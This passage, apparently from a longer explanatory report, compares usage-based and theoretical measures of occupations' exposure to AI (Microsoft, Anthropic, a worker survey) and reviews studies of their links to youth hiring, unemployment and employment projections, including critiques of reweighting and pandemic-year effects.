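Suppose people use chatbots for two of the four tasks in the invented office job, drafting letters and answering written questions. Usage for the other two tasks is below the thresholds. Each task takes a quarter of the working time, has a quarter of the weight and corresponds to its own work activity. For Microsoft's score, completion and scope each have the same value for user goals as for AI actions.

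| Task | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 0.9 completion × 0.6 scope = 0.54 | Augmentation: 0.5 |
| Answering written questions | 0.8 completion × 0.5 scope = 0.40 | Automation: 1 |
| Reconciling company records | Below threshold: 0 | Below threshold: 0 |
| Carrying paper files | Below threshold: 0 | Below threshold: 0 |
| **Average** | **0.235** | **0.375** |

Microsoft's scope of 0.6 for letters means that Copilot showed at least moderate ability in 60% of the conversations about them, not that it wrote 60% of the letters. Anthropic's 0.5 is a discount that the researchers chose. The results of 23.5% and 37.5% therefore don't measure how much of the job AI does. If workers accepted Claude's first draft instead of revising letters with it, Anthropic's score for the job would rise from 0.375 to 0.5, even if they used Claude for exactly the same letters.

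The thresholds also discard information about how much people use AI. Once letters count as covered, the Microsoft score stays the same even if Copilot's users write ten times as many, as long as completion and scope don't change. Neither score depends on how many people in this occupation use a chatbot. The users who took letters over the threshold could all have other jobs.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines the Microsoft and Anthropic scores with three measures of theoretical exposure in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026. It converts all five to percentile ranks before combining them and sorts occupations into four categories, from low to very high. BLS also cautions that the two usage-based scores don't directly measure whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job, and that a high category is not a forecast of job losses.

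Even a direct measure of how much of a job AI does wouldn't be enough to predict what happens to employment. Tomlinson and colleagues cite cash machines, which automated a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers grew.

### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory used observed exposure to look for effects on employment in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. They compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers whose occupations score zero. The estimated change in the gap since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

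The method could detect a relative increase in unemployment of about one percentage point, but could have missed a smaller one. It would have detected a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers, from 3% to 6%.

Unemployment figures can also miss young people trying to start a career. They may have no previous occupation for the survey to record, or they may stop looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2% a month started jobs in unexposed occupations, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

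Some of the young people who didn't enter exposed occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other work or gone back to school. Surveys also tend to record job changes less reliably than employment.

### Young workers in payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used a much larger dataset of records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The August 2026 version has data through June. The study measures exposure mainly by β, as rated by GPT-4, and uses it to divide occupations into five groups.

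Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). This shortfall was 15% in the data through July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The decline among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than more departures, which fits Anthropic's finding about job entry. The 14% and 19% figures measure different things, however. Anthropic's is a fall in the rate at which young people start jobs, while the payroll figure is a shortfall in the number employed.

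Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the automation and augmentation shares from the Anthropic Economic Index. They estimated how each share was related to employment growth, controlling for the other share and for overall Claude use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation share. The augmentation share had no significant association with growth in this age group, but it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers in their forties.

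The researchers call this their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs. The evidence is suggestive, but Anthropic's label describes how a conversation with Claude went and doesn't show whether an employer needed fewer people afterward. The basic decline among young workers also appears with five other exposure measures, including Microsoft's score. Under these measures, employment in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13%.

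Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present their results as estimates of AI's effect. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and adjusting for education changes the results most. Among young workers, employment growth in the most exposed group was about 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In a sample of firms followed since 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer significant.

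This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But education may also be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education would hide some of the effect.

The timing is ambiguous as well. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, then began falling before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022, this relative employment was back to about its 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal could explain the fall up to that point, but not why it continued for more than three years afterward. The results also hold after accounting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates and their suitability for remote work.

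In ADP's payroll records, employment growth for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was about 13 points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. In the national American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the discrepancy. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration. Their results are close in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, so the payroll figures are better evidence about young white-collar workers in those services than about young workers in general.

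## How far the measures agree, and how the choice changes estimates of job effects

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses workers' own reports to measure what share of them use AI for each part of their job. The reports come from a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The August 2026 version of the study pools four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 14,000 workers.

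Respondents gave their job title and then saw the ten most important detailed work activities for that occupation, according to O\*NET. They ticked the ones they did, an average of 4.7. Those who used generative AI at work then ticked the activities for which they regularly used it. An activity's adoption rate is the share of the people doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But the highest adoption rate for any activity is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The respondents come from a paid online panel, which the researchers weighted to match official statistics. The survey misses activities outside the top ten, as well as AI features that people use without noticing.

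### How adoption turns into chat shares

Bick and colleagues also worked out how adoption rates relate to the usage shares in chat logs. The number of chats about an activity depends on how much of all work it makes up, how often workers use AI for it and how many chats each use takes. Dividing by the total number of chats gives

- chat share = (share of all work × adoption rate × chats per use) ÷ total chats

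Suppose that out of 1,000 pieces of work, 100 are reports and 50 are debugging jobs. Workers use AI for 40% of the reports, 40% of the debugging jobs and nothing else.

| | Writing reports | Debugging code |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work | 100 | 50 |
| Adoption rate | 40% | 40% |
| Uses of AI | 40 | 20 |
| Chats per use | 1 | 4 |
| Chats | 40 | 80 |
| **Chat share** | **33%** | **67%** |

Debugging gets twice as many chats as report writing, although it is half as common and both tasks have the same adoption rate. If every use took one chat, report writing would account for two-thirds of the chats. Recovering the adoption rates from the bottom row requires outside data on the amount of each kind of work and the number of chats per use.

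Chat shares can still help to estimate how much AI raises productivity overall. If every use takes the same number of chats, the total gain is the share of all work done with AI multiplied by the average gain across activities, weighted by each activity's share of chats. The share of all work done with AI has to come from a survey.

### Comparing three platforms and a survey

To compare the survey with the logs, Bick and colleagues multiplied each activity's adoption rate by its share of work and converted the results into shares of all AI use. They then calculated correlations across the 332 intermediate work activities.

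| Comparison | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The ordinary correlations are low largely because each platform has a different, very large top activity. Gathering information makes up 23.2% of Copilot use, designing computer systems 16.7% of Claude use and editing 15.1% of ChatGPT use. The top activity in the survey, directing an organization's operations, accounts for only 4.1%. Rank correlations use only the order of the activities and ignore their shares. Broadly the same activities are common or rare on each platform, but the most common ones make up different shares of the total.

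Using nine broad categories instead of 332 activities raises the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude to 0.94, so most of the difference between them is in the narrow labels. Copilot's correlation with Claude remains close to zero.

Some of the differences may reflect changes over time. The Copilot conversations are from 2024, the Claude data from a March 2025 release and the ChatGPT data from a February 2026 release. The comparison doesn't use the newer data Anthropic had published by the August 2026 version.

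### The problem with generic activities

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how models match chats to O\*NET tasks. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use, but O\*NET lists this task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Lawyers also edit, but O\*NET treats that as part of drafting legal documents. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to reword a clause, a model can classify the chat as editing even if nothing in it shows that the user is a lawyer.

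Similarly, an economics professor may ask for help analyzing data for a paper. O\*NET's list for economics professors includes "Research topics in area of expertise", but a model is likely to choose an activity about analyzing data, which isn't on that list.

The comparison shows that a few generic labels are far too common in the logs and many others are slightly too rare, as we would expect if chats from many jobs were getting the same few labels. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't have chats from people whose jobs they knew. They also can't say how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the platforms' users.

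The survey has the opposite limitation, because respondents see only activities from their own occupation's list. A lawyer, for example, can't report editing as a separate use. In earlier waves that included questions about basic activities, writing was the most common use of AI, as it is for work use in OpenAI's data. The 15.1% may therefore be a reasonable estimate of how often people use ChatGPT to edit, but it is misleading when researchers attribute all of that use to the few occupations that have editing on their list.

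### Why occupation scores agree better than chat shares

Copilot's usage shares have almost no correlation with the survey's, yet Microsoft's applicability score has a correlation of 0.73 with human exposure ratings. The main reason is the score's usage threshold, which treats gathering information, at 23.2% of Copilot use, the same as an activity that barely qualifies. This largely removes the disagreement over the size of the top activities. The score and the ratings also both average over O\*NET's description of each occupation, which already makes some agreement likely.

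Anthropic's observed exposure also tracks the older ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations, and a rank correlation of 0.70. Part of this agreement comes from the measure's definition, because a task counts toward observed exposure only if *GPTs are GPTs* rated it as feasible.

### How well exposure predicts adoption

The survey provides a more independent test. Bick and colleagues found that α, which covers only what the model could do by itself, explains less than 5% of the variation in adoption across occupations. β, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software, explains 40%, and ζ, the upper bound, explains 50%. One possible reason for the gap is that today's products already include much of the added software that raters in 2023 had to imagine. Felten's older index, which is based on abilities instead of tasks, explains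 the most, at 53%.

*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) reports a weaker link. Its corrected score, which combines several exposure measures, has a rank correlation of only 0.28 with AI use in the 2024 survey data. Bick and colleagues had four later waves and left out occupations with fewer than 20 respondents, so their adoption rates are probably less noisy.

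Even an excellent occupation score would poorly predict whether an individual worker uses AI. Occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in whether workers use it, and ζ explains 8%. Across individual activities, the activity alone explains 11% of the variation in use, while the activity and the worker together explain 44%. Some people use AI for many parts of their job while others in similar jobs don't use it at all.

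### The case of customer service representatives

Bick and colleagues used ζ to predict each occupation's adoption rate, then compared it with the actual rate. They predicted that 61% of customer service representatives would use AI at work, but only 30% do. Other measures also rank the occupation high.

| Measure | Customer service representatives |
|---|---|
| Exposure rated with news and research evidence | 50% or 88%, depending on the model |
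| Microsoft's applicability score | 7th highest |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | 70%, second highest |
| Adoption predicted from ζ | 61% |
| Adoption reported by workers | 30% |

Many clerical occupations have a similar gap. Among receptionists and information clerks, the predicted rate is 54% and the actual rate is 8%. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardized procedures, confidential data and limited technology skills keep the actual rate low. Chief executives, who have far more freedom in how they work, have an actual rate of 80%, compared with a predicted 52%.

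Employers may also use AI for customer service without giving it to the representatives. If a company's support chatbot runs on Claude, the chatbot's API traffic can raise Anthropic's score for the occupation, but no representative would report using AI. Low adoption among workers is therefore not good evidence that their jobs are safe.

### What Claude users think AI could do

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared its exposure scores with a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. The survey asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, with five answers from "almost none" to "nearly all". Average answers were higher in occupations with higher observed or theoretical exposure. They were generally above the observed score and below the theoretical one.

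Respondents' answers should be lower than theoretical exposure, because AI doing a task entirely alone is a stricter test than AI halving the time a person needs for it. The answers are also about what AI could do, while observed exposure depends on what people use Claude for. They therefore don't show that the truth lies between the two scores. Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for", but the question wasn't about use.

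The sample is also unusual because it excludes people with fewer than five Claude sessions in the study period and only 12% of respondents are women. People who delegated more to Claude thought AI could do more of their work. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of their work that AI could do at about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do more of their work within a year, and the expected increase was about the same in occupations with high and low exposure scores.

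### Changing the platform data in an employment study

Disagreement between measures matters most when researchers use them to estimate AI's effect on jobs. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) argue that such estimates suffer from platform selection, the distortion that arises because a chatbot's users are not a representative sample of workers. They used American Community Survey data on 13.1 million people from 2015 to 2024 to compare how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. They repeated the analysis with ten exposure measures based on Claude or Copilot data.

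Yin and Ogut estimate that employment after 2022 was 0.14 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in Anthropic's observed exposure, which they call the composite. They report that the choice of platform data changes the estimate by a factor of 1.9, based on the eight measures they had not reweighted, which give estimates from −0.116 to −0.222. Both extremes come from Claude.ai, the first from December 2024 data and the second from February 2026 data, so the factor of 1.9 is a difference between two dates on one platform, not between two companies' platforms.

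Yin and Ogut describe the ten estimates as "uniformly negative", but they also say that consumer and API data from Anthropic give opposite signs. These statements refer to different calculations:

| Claude data and method | Consumer | API |
|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation shares, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.144 |
| Raw conversation shares, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.152 |
| Composite rebuilt for each channel, August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 |
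| Composite rebuilt for each channel, November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 |
| Composite rebuilt for each channel, February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 |

The sign changes only when the composite is rebuilt separately for each channel. None of the three positive estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only one of the three negative estimates is significant at the 5% level. The two channels also cover different occupations, so switching channels changes both the score and the people in the analysis. For February 2026, the consumer estimate uses 5.8 million records and the API estimate uses 4.5 million.

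Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to the user base, because both channels use Claude and the same method of classifying chats. But people also use the two channels for different tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks, for example, make up 52% of API use and 32% of Claude.ai use. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of different users from the effect of different tasks.

### Reweighting to the workforce

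Yin and Ogut try to remove the distortion by dividing each occupation's exposure score by its overrepresentation on the platform:

- reweighted score = original score × (share of employment ÷ share of conversations)

This shrinks the composite's employment estimate by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. Copilot's estimate shrinks by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110, and remains significant. Yin and Ogut take the larger drop for Anthropic as a sign that its users are less like the general workforce.

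But the formula favors large occupations. Suppose two occupations both score 0.5 and each accounts for 1% of conversations. If one employs 2% of workers and the other 0.1%, their reweighted scores are 1.0 and 0.05, solely because one employs more people. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers move to the top of the reweighted ranking. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that applying the formula to raw conversation shares leaves only the size of each occupation.

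They also report that customer service representatives rise 145 places. According to the note to the chart of these movements, the starting point is a ranking by share of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic's published score is a different measure and already ranks customer service representatives second, so they couldn't rise 145 places from there.

A deeper problem is that observed exposure also uses a threshold, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) puts at 0.0025% of Claude traffic, or about 100 queries. Conversations beyond the threshold don't raise the score, so dividing by overrepresentation corrects for inflation that didn't occur. Platform selection can still distort the score by keeping tasks of underrepresented workers below the threshold, but reweighting can't fix this because those tasks contribute zero.

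The formula also uses the tasks in users' chats as a proxy for their occupations. It therefore counts managers as underrepresented on Claude.ai, even though they were heavily overrepresented in Anthropic's user survey.

The 93% is therefore weak evidence of how much platform selection matters. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true effect. This assumes that the remaining bias, from the choice of tasks within each occupation, works in the same direction as the bias they removed. They say current data can't verify that assumption.

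### The pandemic years

Leaving out 2020 and 2021 matters at least as much as reweighting. Without those years, the composite's original estimate shrinks from −0.139 to −0.003, leaving almost no effect for reweighting to remove. Copilot's estimate remains much larger in size, at −0.161. With those years excluded and no reweighting, estimates from the eight measures range from −0.001 to −0.162, a far bigger spread than the factor of 1.9.

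*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* offers a likely reason. Highly exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online, so employment trends had diverged before ChatGPT existed. Yin and Ogut's tests for such earlier differences conflict. They report in one passage that none of seven measures shows a significant difference, but six do in their robustness checks.

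### Official job projections

Yin and Ogut also repeated a calculation by Massenkoff and McCrory that relates exposure to the BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034. With the published composite, projected growth is 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure. Reweighting reduces the difference to 0.38 points. The objections to the reweighting formula apply here too, and the projections are forecasts, not observed job losses.

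Replacing the score altogether changes the estimate more. With Copilot data, projected growth is 1.50 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the measure. With ChatGPT data, which cover only broad occupational groups, it is 1.74 points higher. With the share of workers who report AI use in the 2024 survey data, it is 1.67 points higher. Adoption is highest in management, professional and computing jobs, so the survey result may reflect the prospects of those jobs more than AI's effect on them.

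The choice of measure also determines which workers count as highly exposed. Yin and Ogut compared the most exposed quarter of occupations in Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment analysis with the top quarter on a Copilot-based measure. Only 28% of the occupations in either group were in both. When they used Claude.ai conversation shares instead, the overlap was 19%.

Steele and Cruz deal with this kind of disagreement in their career advice by averaging five exposure models, including their own. Averaging can cancel out random errors in scores that measure the same thing. It helps less when one score measures what a model could do and another measures what people use it for, because a middling average could then describe a job where AI is capable but unused.
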